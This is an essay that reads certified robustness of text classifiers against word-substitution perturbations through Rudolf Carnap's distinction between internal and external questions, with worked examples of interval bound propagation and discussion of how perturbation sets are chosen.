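# Robustness certificates for text classifiers read through Carnap: truth within a framework and the choice of a perturbation set

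## Robustness certificates and Carnap's two kinds of question

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or spam or not spam for an email. A robustness certificate is a proof that the label stays the same if someone rewords the text in any of a specified set of ways. Someone has to choose this set, from many possible ones, before there is anything to prove. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), working on other problems, distinguished questions that people answer by the rules of a system they have already adopted from the question of whether to adopt the system. His distinction seems to suit robustness certificates, though how well it fits depends on the details of both.

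### What a certificate states

Classifiers that do well on ordinary text can fail on text that a human reader would find hardly different. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) give the example of an attacker who reverses a film review's classification by changing "best" to "better", "made" to "delivered" and "films" to "movies". When an adversary chose the substitutions, their normally trained classifier correctly classified only 8% of the reviews in a standard collection. An altered version of an input is called a perturbation of it, whether an attacker or a careless typist made the change.

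One can search for damaging perturbations by trial and error and repair the classifier after finding each one. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, notes that an attacker who knows the repair can usually get around it. A certificate covers every perturbation in a set, including those nobody has thought to try.

Write x for the original text and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the label it returns for x. Write S(x) for the perturbation set, the stated collection of altered versions of x, and x' for any one member of that collection. A certificate for x then establishes that

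for every x' in S(x), f(x') = f(x).

The statement is hard to prove mostly because of the words "for every". A single member of S(x) with a different label makes it false, so testing can prove it only by trying every member. A six-word review with five choices at each position, including the original word, has 5^6 = 15,625 versions. For the real reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median was 10^31 versions and the maximum 10^271. A prover therefore has to reason about the set as a whole.

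S(x) can take quite different forms. Jia and colleagues list similar words for each position in the text, and their set contains every text made by picking one entry from each list. In *CluCERT* (2025), the set contains every text that differs from the original in at most d words, whatever the new words are. In *AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), it contains every text reachable from x by at most r deletions, insertions or substitutions, though the certifier may permit only some of these operations. If x is "The film was good", the sets of *CluCERT* and *AdaptDel* include "The film was dull" as soon as they allow one substitution, whereas the word lists of Jia and colleagues are meant to exclude it.

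The f(x) on the right-hand side of the formula is the classifier's own output on the original text and need not be the correct label. Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues instead count any x' as a failure if the classifier does not give it the true label. The formula above, like *CluCERT*, compares the classifier's outputs only with each other, so a classifier that wrongly labels a glowing review negative may still receive a certificate proving that the wrong label is stable.

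The absence of a certificate also does not show that the classifier is fragile. In the terms used in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), a certificate is sound but not complete. The label is constant over the set whenever the method grants a certificate, but the method may withhold one even when the label is constant. Li and colleagues explain that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known method for it has a running time that stays manageable as the network grows. Most methods therefore compute a cautious estimate of the worst case and return no verdict when that estimate is too cautious.

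### Exact certificates and high-probability certificates

Some methods prove the statement with certainty. One is interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper bounds through a network to calculate a limit, sometimes a loose one, on how bad its output can be over a set. Other methods, chiefly randomized smoothing, establish the statement with a stated probability. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from the vote, so the f in the formula is the voting classifier, not the underlying network. An exact vote would require infinitely many copies, so the certifier relies on a sample, which may be unrepresentative. Huang and colleagues draw 4,000 altered copies per text for this step.

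Li and colleagues distinguish exact from probabilistic methods by what happens when some member of S(x) changes the label. An exact method always withholds the certificate in that case, while a probabilistic method withholds it with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number fixed in advance, such as 0.001.

A certificate at 99.9% makes a claim about every member of S(x). The 99.9% refers to the certifier's random draws and measures how rarely such a procedure certifies a text that it should not, rather than the share of rewordings that keep the label. The allowance for error often makes little practical difference. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 500 test images with α at 0.001 and compared the plain count of correct, certified images with a stricter lower bound that corrects for wrong certifications,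 and the two curves almost coincided.

Zargarbashi and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee that takes much less computation. They replace the certificate with a quick substitute test and bound how often, averaged over future inputs, the test approves an input whose label a perturbation has flipped. In one image experiment, with that average held to at most 5%, certification took one run of the network per image, compared with 1,950 for randomized smoothing, and the share of images that passed fell from about 70% to 56%. Because the bound holds only on average, it does not establish the formula above for any particular text, even with a probability attached.

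### Certified accuracy

A certificate concerns a single input. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers report its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and for which the certifier also produces a certificate over the chosen set. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 test reviews correctly, and the certifier produces certificates for 70 of those 90 and for 4 of the 10 mistakes. The certified accuracy is 70%, because the four certified mistakes do not count.

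Certified accuracy depends on S as well as on the classifier. A proof for one perturbation set also holds for any smaller set it contains, but a proof for the smaller set may not hold for the larger. For a fixed classifier, enlarging S can therefore reduce the number of texts for which the formula is true but cannot increase it. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy at a stated radius, which fixes the size of the set, and Huang and colleagues plot it against the number of texts that the certificate covers. Without some such indication, a certified accuracy of 70% is not a definite claim. Even a count of covered texts does not specify which texts are covered, since two sets of equal size may have no reworded text in common.

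### Where the perturbation set comes from

The theorem refers to the set S and would mean nothing without it, but that does not mean the proof gives a reason for choosing S. Jia and colleagues compute their bounds from what they already have: the input, the model's parameters and the perturbation set. They chose the word lists behind the set so that a reworded text is likely to be grammatical and to keep its label, and they based the lists on earlier ones whose results human judges had reviewed. These are good reasons, partly empirical, but no step of the proof uses them.

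For example, suppose someone adds "dreadful" to the permitted substitutes for "good". S(x) is now a different set, and a poor choice for most purposes, but the method runs as before and either returns a certificate or fails to. If it returns one, the certificate is true, because the classifier does give the same label to every text in S(x). The calculation has no term for what the words mean, so the bad substitution doesn't show up as an error.

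Certificates based on edit distance are only a partial exception, because the certifier still chooses the kind of perturbation set, even if not its size. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues does not need the radius r to be fixed beforehand; it tries larger and larger radii and returns the largest that it can certify. But the certifier must first decide to measure closeness by edits, and then enter the permitted edit operations and α before the algorithm runs. Whether the resulting radius is large enough is a separate question, and Zargarbashi and colleagues observe that in use a certificate comes down to a comparison with a radius that somebody has fixed in advance. In their limitations section, Huang and colleagues call edit distance "a syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, which is a fair description but not one that could have been part of their proof.

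### Carnap on frameworks

Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group around Moritz Schlick from which logical empiricism grew. Its members wanted philosophy to give up metaphysics and analyse the language of science instead. Empiricists distrust abstract entities such as numbers and properties because nobody can observe them, but physics can hardly do without numbers. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) set out to show that an empiricist may speak of numbers without accepting a Platonic doctrine about a realm of numbers. To do so, he distinguished two kinds of question about what exists.

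To speak about a new kind of entity, we have to introduce new expressions and rules for their use, which together form what Carnap calls a linguistic framework. The framework for the natural numbers contains numerals such as "five", words for properties and relations such as "odd" and "greater than", the general term "number", variables for sentences beginning "for every n", and the customary rules of deduction. He regards the general term and the variables as the essential part. The general term lets us say that five is a number, and the variables let us say things about numbers in general. Accepting a framework means accepting its rules for forming and testing statements.

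Carnap calls questions asked within a framework internal questions. His simplest example comes from the thing language, his name for the everyday way of speaking about observable objects in space and time. We answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking. Whether King Arthur actually lived is harder to find out, but investigators proceed in a similar way, collecting observations and weighing them by rules that make some count for an answer and others against it. In the framework of numbers, questions are answered by proof instead of observation. The answer to "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is yes, because 101 is prime, and proving this takes only the rules of arithmetic. An internal question may thus be empirical or logical. Either way it has a right answer, and whoever asserts an answer must support it with evidence if the question is empirical and with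 a proof if it is logical.

Philosophers have also asked whether the world of things is real, or whether there really are numbers. Carnap points out that "There are numbers" has an internal reading on which it is trivially true, because it follows from "Five is a number". Those who have argued over it at length evidently mean a different question, one that comes before accepting the framework and concerns the framework as a whole. Carnap calls this an external question and objects that nobody has said what would settle it. In the scientific sense, recognising something as real means fitting it into the system of things according to the rules, and this procedure cannot apply to the system itself. He imagines one philosopher who affirms that numbers are real and another who denies it, and says he can think of no evidence that both would accept as relevant. Until they name some, he treats theirs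 as a pseudo-question that is theoretical only in its wording. Whether to use the framework's forms of expression is a genuine question, but a practical one.

### Why a framework is expedient or not, and what facts have to do with it

Carnap concludes from this that accepting a framework is neither true nor false. It could be true or false only if it involved an assertion, and the only candidate is that the system of entities as a whole is real, a claim to which he can attach no content. We can instead ask whether a framework is expedient, meaning suited to the purpose people want it for. Expediency comes in degrees and varies with the purpose, so a language that is good for reporting measurements may be clumsy for something else.

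Facts still bear on the choice of a framework. Carnap says that the decision, though not itself a piece of knowledge, will usually be "influenced by theoretical knowledge", as other deliberate decisions are. The framework's purpose determines which considerations are relevant, and people can find out how efficient or simple it will be to use. He illustrates this with the coordinates that physicists use for points in space and time. Every measurement yields a rational number (a fraction), so no experiment would conflict with a physics that allowed only rational coordinates. Physicists still use the real numbers, mainly because they make the mathematics simpler. Ordinary geometry, for example, needs √2, the length of the diagonal of a square with side 1, and √2 is not a fraction. Experience has far more influence on the choice of three spatial coordinates. Carnap says that common observation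 strongly suggests three but doesn't force the choice, and that it might be advisable to use four if investigators ever confirmed beyond reasonable doubt that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance.

In the same passage, Carnap distinguishes three readings of "Are there (really) space-time points?" It may be an internal question, to which the answer is trivially yes. It may be a clumsy way of asking "Shall we introduce these forms into our language?", which calls for a decision. Or it may be a question about whether our experience is such that these forms will prove expedient and fruitful. Carnap classes this last question as factual and empirical, though its answer is a matter of degree. So a person who recommends a framework can be wrong about how well it will serve, and observation can show this. On his view, however, a framework's usefulness does not establish its truth. The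 success of the thing language in daily life makes it "advisable to accept" that language, but is not evidence that the thing world is real. Carnap records in a footnote that W. V. Quine recognised no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting an assertion made in it.

People grow up with the thing language and accept it as a matter of course, without necessarily deciding to. Carnap calls it a matter of choice in the sense that they are free to keep using it or stop, and could in principle build another.

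### The principle of tolerance

Carnap's view that we are free to choose a language predates his 1950 article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tolerance, Metaphysics, and Meta-Ontology*, he first stated it explicitly in 1932, in a debate with Otto Neurath about the proper form for sentences that record observations. The best-known version is in *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934, English translation 1937). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Syntax of Language* explains that a language in that book includes axioms, definitions and rules of inference as well as a vocabulary and grammar, so whoever chooses a language also chooses what follows from what.

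Carnap arrived at the principle through a dispute among mathematicians. Suppose someone assumes that every number has a property P and derives a contradiction. Classical mathematicians conclude that not every number has P, and then that some number lacks it. The intuitionists, led by L. E. J. Brouwer, rejected the second conclusion. They held that nobody may claim such a number exists without producing one or giving a method that would produce one in finitely many steps. To block the inference, Brouwer gave up the law of excluded middle, under which either a statement or its negation holds. Each side believed it was defending the correct account of mathematics.

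Carnap responded by constructing two languages and describing both exactly. In Language I, a speaker can say "there is a number such that ..." only up to a stated limit. The speaker therefore cannot state the disputed conclusion, that somewhere among all the numbers there is one without P, and so the law of excluded middle can stay. Language I meets some of the intuitionists' chief demands in a simpler way than Brouwer's. Language II contains Language I and adds the unlimited forms that classical mathematics needs. Carnap does not claim that either language is the only justifiable one. He proposes that mathematicians stop asking what numbers or existence are like, and instead ask how they want to set up the language they are building and what consequences will follow from that choice.

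Carnap then states his principle of tolerance in general form: "It is not our business to set up prohibitions, but to arrive at conventions." He adds that in logic there are no morals, and everyone may build a form of language as he wishes. He grants that past prohibitions were useful because they drew attention to differences that people had overlooked. But one can mark a difference without forbidding anything, either by defining it or by studying two languages side by side, as geometers study Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry.

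Carnap attaches one duty to this freedom. Anyone who wants to discuss a language "must state his methods clearly", giving its rules instead of philosophical arguments for it. He was thinking of the intuitionists, who had mostly described their demands so loosely that he could say only that Language I satisfied them "in a certain sense". When the rules are explicit, other people can work out their consequences, which don't depend on anyone's preference and may include a contradiction.

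Carnap ends his 1950 article by extending the same freedom to workers in every special field, who may use whatever forms of expression seem useful to them. He writes that the work itself will sooner or later eliminate the forms that have no function. He does not extend this tolerance to assertions, and in the last sentence he asks readers to be cautious in making them and critical in examining them.

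## The Carnapian reading of a certificate, and whether a perturbation set is a framework

The Carnapian reading of robustness certificates consists of two claims. The first is that a certificate answers an internal question. Once someone has fixed the classifier f, the text x and the perturbation set S(x), the rules of mathematics determine whether f gives every member of S(x) the same label, and anyone who asserts that it does needs a proof. The second is that the choice of S answers an external question. People adopt a perturbation set because it suits their purpose, as they might adopt a language, and the choice is neither true nor false.

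A small search of preprints and the open web, but not philosophy journals, found no earlier application of Carnap to robustness certificates, so the two claims are a new proposal. The closest work is *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021), which applies Carnap's standards for replacing a vague concept with an exact one to the explanations AI systems give.

Specialists in verification already treat the choice of what to prove as a problem of its own. Cordeiro et al. (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, include a diagram of the field that labels the specification "external" and separates it from the formal property that a verifier checks. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) counts finding such properties among the hardest problems in the field, and calls it the least discussed. Its main example is robustness. Much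 of the literature defines a small perturbation by a numerical distance between two inputs, which makes sense for image pixels but very little sense for sentences. The book concludes that finding "the right properties" is difficult and depends on the domain, but a property, or a set of rewordings, can be right in several senses.

### Four meanings of "the right set"

Like Carnap's question about space-time points, the question "Is S the right set of rewordings?" divides into a trivial internal question, a practical question and an empirical question about usefulness.

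Suppose a certifier defines "permitted rewording of x" as "member of S(x)". The texts in S(x) are then the permitted rewordings of x by definition. The membership question is whether a particular text belongs to S(x). Answering it for a long text may take some work, since every word has to appear on the right list, but the lists determine the answer.

The adoption question is whether to use S to issue certificates. The answer is a decision, which nobody could prove true. A company that writes S into a contract has made that decision.

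The usefulness question is whether certificates over S serve people's purpose for them. Facts bear on the answer, which is a matter of degree. *When to Trust AI* (2023), a survey of certification methods, reports two relevant findings. In one study, some standard types of network were so brittle under word substitution that certifying them might be unworkable, and a set over which hardly any text gets a certificate is not much use. In another, models trained to withstand word substitution, for example with interval bound propagation, did not withstand manipulations of syntax and meaning. The researchers argued that language models need a different notion of robustness, one that covers phenomena such as negation and sarcasm. Their evidence is a good reason to want a different S, but it does not count against any certificate over the old one, because a model can keep its label under every listed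 substitution and still change it when someone rearranges the sentence.

Someone who asks whether S is the right set may also mean a fourth thing, which has no counterpart in Carnap's passage. They may want to know whether competent readers take x and the texts in S(x) to say the same thing. This meaning question is a factual question in ordinary English. It is easy to confuse with the usefulness question, but the two can have different answers. The operator of a spam filter may want the label to stay the same when a spammer changes "cheap watches" to "cheap handbags", so a set that contains both messages is useful even though they say different things. A set that allows only "movie" for "film" may preserve the meaning for every reader but protect against almost nothing.

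Carnap does not seem to have thought such questions empty. Eklund (2023) points out in *Carnapian Frameworks Revisited* that Carnap devoted a 1955 article to making sense of synonymy in natural languages. Eklund also distinguishes four kinds of question in Carnap. The fourth kind is confused, because a philosopher asks whether the entities are real but means none of the other three questions. The equivalent for perturbation sets would be to ask whether S is right in some sense unrelated to definitions, purposes or readers. It is hard to think of anything that would settle that question, or of anyone who certifies classifiers asking it.

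The second claim of the reading therefore covers less than it first appears to, because only the adoption question calls for a decision. Two engineers who disagree about whether "decent" belongs on the list for "good" may be disagreeing about English, in which case one of them may be wrong.

### Whether S is a framework

Both claims treat S as if it were a framework in Carnap's sense. This looks plausible if frameworks are described loosely. *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) describes external questions as choices about adopting "a mode of speech or a theoretical framework", and a perturbation set could perhaps pass for a very small theoretical framework.

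Carnap's own account is stricter, since it requires a general term and variables for a new kind of entity. It does not require new names, because the language may already contain words such as "blue" before anyone introduces a framework for properties. Choosing a perturbation set meets neither requirement, because it introduces no new kind of entity. The variable x' in a certificate ranges over texts, which mathematicians could already discuss as finite strings of symbols before anyone chose S. "Member of S(x)" is a new predicate that applies to some of those strings, much as "greater than a hundred" applies to some numbers. Asking for a prime number greater than a million instead of one greater than a hundred raises a new question within the same framework, and replacing one perturbation set with another appears to do the same.

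Interpreters disagree about what Carnap meant by a framework, so the answer should not rest on one passage. On the interpretation Eklund prefers, a framework is a language or a fragment of one. On the other he considers, truth itself is relative to a framework, so "there are numbers" might be true relative to one framework and not to another. Carnap called his frameworks linguistic and named one the "thing language", and in his 1950 article he never describes a truth as holding only relative to a framework.

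Eklund (2009) gives the example of two people arguing over whether the tomato is a fruit. They may be asking whether "the tomato is a fruit" is true in the English they both speak, which is an internal question. Or they may be asking whether it would be more useful to speak a slightly different English in which that sentence is true, which is a practical question. If they agree on both points and still want to know whether the tomato is really a fruit, independently of any language, they are confused.

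Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, took Eklund to be claiming that a framework is just a natural language such as English, and raised three objections. Carnap writes of constructing frameworks and laying down rules for them, which would be an odd way to talk about English. People can ask in English which language they should use, so this practical question would be internal, although Carnap meant it to be external. Carnap also calls certain sentences of the number framework analytic, meaning true by the rules of the language alone, but he says elsewhere that the term applies only to languages with explicit rules.

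Broughton proposes instead that frameworks are what Carnap called semantical systems, formal languages whose rules determine which strings of symbols are sentences, under what conditions a sentence is true, and how strongly one sentence confirms another. The question "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is in English, but it counts as internal because one can translate it straightforwardly into such a system. One can do this when the speaker is prepared to say in what circumstances the answer would be yes and what evidence would be relevant. Broughton classes every other question as external.

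Eklund replies that he never held the view Broughton attributes to him. He claimed only that frameworks are languages, and his argument works equally well for natural and constructed ones. To show this, he repeats the tomato example with a formula from a constructed logical language in place of the English sentence. He also objects that Broughton's definition is too broad, because it would make any question too vague to translate external, whereas Carnap reserved the word for philosophical questions about the existence of a whole system of entities. Eklund concedes that his earlier account left the place of practical questions unclear. He now suggests that the internal/external distinction was never meant to cover every question, and that internal questions, like external ones, may all concern existence.

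A perturbation set is not a framework on any of these accounts. S(x) is a collection of texts and has no grammar or rules of inference of its own, so a certifier who swaps one collection for another still reasons in the same language by the same rules. On Broughton's account, the decision about how much evidence to require is a better candidate for a framework choice. One certifier may assert that f is constant over S(x) only after an exact proof, while another also asserts it after testing a random sample, with a one in a thousand risk of wrongly granting a certificate. They differ over a rule for accepting statements, and Carnap counted such rules as part of what people accept when they accept a framework.

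The dispute matters more for the meaning question. If a framework were just English, as in the view that Broughton criticises, "Do 'The film was good' and 'The film was decent' say the same thing?" would be an internal question with a factual answer. On the view that Eklund actually defends, it is still a question in a language, and its answer is as factual as the answer about the tomato, but the label "internal" may not apply if Carnap meant it only for questions of existence. We can avoid this problem by asking a question of existence instead, namely whether S(x) contains a text that competent readers take to say something different from x.

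On Broughton's account, whether the question about meaning is internal or external depends on who asks it. If a certifier can say which readers count, what to ask them and how much agreement is enough, the question translates into a formal system and is internal. A certifier who wants to know whether the sentences truly mean the same, but cannot say what would be evidence either way, is asking an external question, which has no factual content. The certifier chooses some of these details, such as whether eight readers in ten are enough, but the readers then answer as they see fit and may not give the answer the certifier wants. So all three accounts allow the meaning question a factual answer, although Broughton's requires the certifier to make it precise first.

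### Relative content and relative truth

One might summarise the reading as the claim that a certificate is true relative to the perturbation set S, but this claim has two interpretations, and one is mistaken.

Let x be "The film was good". Let A(x) contain the texts that a short list of synonyms allows, such as "The film was decent" and "The movie was good", and let B(x) contain every text that differs from x in at most one word, including "The film was dull". Suppose that f labels everything in A(x) positive but labels "The film was dull" negative. Then

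f is constant over A(x)

is true, and

f is constant over B(x)

is false. Both sentences belong to the ordinary mathematics of functions and sets. Neither needs a rider such as "for those who accept A". A certifier who considers lists of synonyms worthless can still go through the proof for A(x), and if it is correct must accept the result.

Researchers do state different kinds of robustness in common terms. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) gives a single scheme for specifying many concepts of robustness for classifiers. It attributes the differences between them mainly to what people want "robustness" to capture, and much less to theoretical or empirical disagreement. *TorchLean* (2026) describes software written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Users can define a network, run it and verify its properties from one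 shared definition, and the software checks certificates from outside tools against that definition before accepting them. In such an arrangement, someone could write the claims about A(x) and B(x) one under the other.

The content of the shorter sentence "f is robust at x" does vary with S. A certifier who works with A can use it to mean that f is constant over A(x), and one who works with B can use it to mean that f is constant over B(x). If the first affirms the sentence and the second denies it, they have not contradicted each other, and in the example both are right. *TorchLean* describes a similar practical danger, in which a bug changes the property that the verifier checks while everything still looks compatible.

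In *Multitude, Tolerance and Language-Transcendence*, a paper on Carnap's logic, Eklund (2012) makes the general point that a choice of language can change which proposition a sentence expresses but not whether that proposition is true. "All bachelors are unmarried" would be false if "unmarried" meant untidy, but nobody concludes that the marital status of bachelors is relative to a language. According to Eklund, someone who says that something is a fact relative to one language and not to another is confusing a sentence with what it is used to say. "True relative to S" can cause the same confusion. The phrase is harmless if it means that one has to know S to know what the certifier is claiming, but wrong if it means that the claim, once understood, is true for some people and not for others.

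How far this separates certificates from Carnap's frameworks depends on how we interpret Carnap. Eklund lists several philosophers, including David Chalmers, who have at times described Carnap as a relativist. If they are right, truth is relative for Carnap but not for certificates, and the comparison fails on its central point. If Eklund is right that Carnap did not make truth relative either, the difference is smaller.

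Even then, a difference remains. People who use different frameworks may be unable to state each other's claims. For instance, someone confined to Carnap's Language I can neither assert nor deny the unlimited existence claims of Language II. But the users of A and B can each state the other's claim exactly and check it.

### What is left of the reading

The first claim holds, but with a different framework. A certificate does settle an internal question, in the sense that accepted rules determine the answer, but the framework is ordinary mathematics together with an exact description of f, and the perturbation set S is part of the question.

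The second claim needs more revision. Choosing S is a practical decision, but not an external question in Carnap's strict sense, since nobody is deciding whether to accept a whole system of entities. The choice better fits Carnap's idea of explication, which Broughton places at the centre of Carnap's philosophy by 1950. To explicate an inexact concept is to replace it, for certain purposes, with an exact one that has explicit rules for its use. "Harmless rewording" is an inexact concept, and a perturbation set can serve as its exact replacement. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Carnap says that, strictly speaking, it makes no good sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, because the original concept was too vague for the question to have a clear answer. One should ask instead whether the explication is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than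 another.

*An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* lists Carnap's main criteria for an explication as similarity to the old concept, exactness and fruitfulness. A perturbation set is exact if it is properly defined. Whether it is similar enough to the ordinary idea of a harmless rewording depends largely on the answer to the meaning question, and whether it is fruitful is close to the usefulness question. The criteria also explain why facts about readers do not determine the choice of set. Broughton notes that an explication that only reproduced the old meaning would have failed, because the aim is to improve on it. The spam filter's operator has a good reason to treat watches and handbags alike, even though readers would not call swapping one for the other a rewording.

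Seen this way, choosing the perturbation set S is an engineering problem. Carnap compared choosing a language for physics with choosing a motor for a freight aeroplane. In remarks quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that the two problems are quite different but called both, in a sense, engineering problems. The comparison fits the choice of a perturbation set better than the choice of a language for physics.

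This freedom extends to the definition of S but not to claims about rewordings in the ordinary sense. Let M(x) be the set of texts that competent readers take to say the same as x. A certificate over S(x) supports the claim that the label survives every harmless rewording only if S(x) contains all of M(x). Treating the certificate as a mark of quality requires roughly the reverse, that every text in S(x) either belongs to M(x) or deserves the same label as x for some other reason. Otherwise f may be certified because it ignores a change that should have mattered. Both assumptions are factual, and the proof over S(x) supports neither. For example, if the list of substitutes for "film" omits "picture", the certificate over that list can be true while the claim about harmless rewordings is false.

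## Case: certificates over a table of synonyms

A table of synonyms fits the revised Carnapian reading better than any other kind of perturbation set, because somebody compiles it before the proof begins, and anyone can read it, strike out an entry and run the proof again. Jia and colleagues at Stanford and a second group, mostly at DeepMind, published certificates over such tables at the same conference in 2019. The second group's paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019), was led by a different Huang from the one behind *AdaptDel*. Researchers have since improved on both groups' results, but still build perturbation sets in much the same way.

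### How the tables are built

Jia and colleagues adapted their table from an attack that Alzantot and colleagues had published in 2018. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words inside a model and let a program measure how far apart two words are. In ordinary embeddings "good" and "bad" may be close together, because they appear in similar sentences. The table instead uses counter-fitted embeddings, which researchers have adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A word's candidate replacements are its eight nearest neighbours, excluding any beyond a fixed distance. The classifier uses different embeddings.

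A language model, which estimates how probable a passage is, then filters the candidate substitutes at each position in the text. It compares the probability of the passage with the original word and with the substitute, using up to six words on either side. Jia and colleagues reject a substitute if it lowers the logarithm of the probability by more than 5.

Jia and colleagues also changed how the substitutions combine. Alzantot's attack replaced one word at a time and recomputed the lists from the altered text, so one replacement could permit or rule out others. The attack could also replace the same word repeatedly until its meaning had drifted. This made it hard to determine which texts the attack could reach. Jia and colleagues compute every list from the original text and allow one replacement per position, so the lists alone determine S(x). Carnap similarly wanted the intuitionists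 to replace their loosely described demands with explicit rules.

Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part of speech. They also kept S(x) small by setting a budget, δ, for the number of words that may change in one text. Their test sentences had at most 49 variants with one substitution, 674 with two and 5,136 with three, few enough for a computer to try them all. Jia and colleagues set no budget, and their median number of variants was 10^31. With eight substitutes per word, a text needs only 33 replaceable words to exceed that number.

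### One classifier and two tables

The effect of the table is easiest to see with a classifier simple enough to check by hand. Take the review "Good film, fine plot" and a linear scorer, which gives each word a score, adds up the scores and then adds a bias of −0.5. It calls the review positive if the total is above zero. "Film" scores 0 and has no substitutes. The other words have these:

| Word in the review | Permitted substitutes |
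|---|---|
| good (+2.0) | great (+2.5), decent (+0.6) |
| fine (+0.8) | okay (+0.2), nice (+1.0) |
| plot (0) | story (−0.1) |

The original scores 2.0 + 0.8 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.3. Counting the original, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 variants. Because the score is a sum, we can find the lowest-scoring one by taking the lowest entry in each row. This gives "Decent film, okay story", which scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.2. Since this score is positive, all 18 are, and the review is certified.

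If "good" can also become "passable" (−0.1), there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 variants. The worst, "Passable film, okay story", scores −0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.5. "Passable film, okay plot" is also negative, at −0.4. The other 22 variants keep the label, but certification fails because it requires all 24 to keep it.

As with the sets A(x) and B(x) in the previous section, the two verdicts do not conflict, because they concern different sets.

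We cannot tell from the sums which table to prefer. "Passable" is fainter praise than "good", which is a reason to leave it out, but "decent" is fainter too, and the shorter table allows it. One might also read "Passable film, okay story" as lukewarm at best. If so, the classifier may be right to change its label, and the failed certificate does not show a fault in the classifier.

### How interval bound propagation finds the worst case

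Taking the lowest entry in each row is the simplest form of interval bound propagation. In a neural network, the certifier has to do something similar at every layer. Jia and colleagues start with the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes and record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. These limits define a box that contains all of these embeddings.

The next step is usually a weighted sum. To find its lowest possible value, the certifier uses the lower limit of each input with a positive weight and the upper limit of each input with a negative weight. The highest value comes from the opposite choices. Many networks then apply a function that never falls as its input rises, so the certifier only has to apply it to both limits. Jia and colleagues added rules for other operations that text classifiers use. For example, when a network multiplies two quantities, the lowest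 and highest possible results are always among the four products of their limits.

At the last layer, the certifier has a lower and an upper limit on each label's score. If the lower limit of the predicted label is above the upper limit of every other label, no permitted variant can change the prediction. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary runs of the network, however many variants there are.

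The limits may be wider than necessary, because the box also contains points that do not correspond to any word. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, with "film" at (0, 1) and "movie" at (1, 0). The classifier adds the coordinates and labels the text positive if the sum is above 0.5. The sum is 1 for both words, but each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1 over the box, so the calculated limits on the sum are 0 and 2. Because the lower limit is below 0.5, the method does not give a certificate, even though swapping the words would not change the label.

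Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to perform well in its calculated worst case, starting with small boxes and gradually enlarging them. They also added a trainable layer that, before any limits are calculated, moves the embeddings to positions where a box fits them more tightly. Without this layer, they could not get a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for development.

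A box cannot limit the number of substitutions, since it also covers texts in which every word changes at once. Huang and colleagues therefore use a different shape, built from all the texts that differ from the original by one substitution. Each substitution moves the embeddings, and they extend each move to δ times its length in the same direction. The region spanned by the original and these extended points contains every text with up to δ substitutions. If δ is 2, for example, a text with two substitutions lies midway between the ends of the two doubled moves.

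The region also contains many points that don't correspond to any text. In the film review example, with the shorter table and a budget of two, changing "good" to "decent" lowers the score by 1.4. Doubling that change produces no actual text, but the point is in the region, and it lowers the score by 2.8, from 2.3 to −0.5. The method therefore does not issue a certificate, even though no variant with at most two substitutions scores below 0.3.

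Huang and colleagues say they verify the larger region "in the interests of computational feasibility". A certificate for that region also holds for S(x), but if verification fails for the larger region, this does not show that the label changes within S(x) or that S(x) was a poor choice.

### The results, and what later work changed

Jia and colleagues tested their method on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a classifier decides whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. On a sample of 1,000 IMDB reviews, their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. It remained correct on 75.0% after a search for damaging substitutions, so the share of reviews on which it withstands every substitution lies between these two figures. For an ordinarily trained network of the same type, the corresponding figures were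 0.1% and 7.9%. Robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The best certified accuracy on SNLI was 72.7%.

Huang and colleagues could measure robustness exactly by trying every variant of each test sentence. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and allowed up to three substitutions per sentence. A network trained with interval bounds classified every variant correctly for 76.5% of the test sentences, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered sentences was 81.7%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary training. The gap in robustness is far smaller than on IMDB, at least partly because each sentence has far fewer variants than an IMDB review.

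In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) reported 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. Their table counts two words as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which measures how nearly the embeddings point in the same direction, is at least 0.8. An attacker may replace every word in the text. They used randomized smoothing, so each certificate carries a risk of error, which they set at 1%. Because the method needs only the classifier's outputs, they could apply it to BERT, a large pretrained language model that the interval methods of 2019 could not handle.

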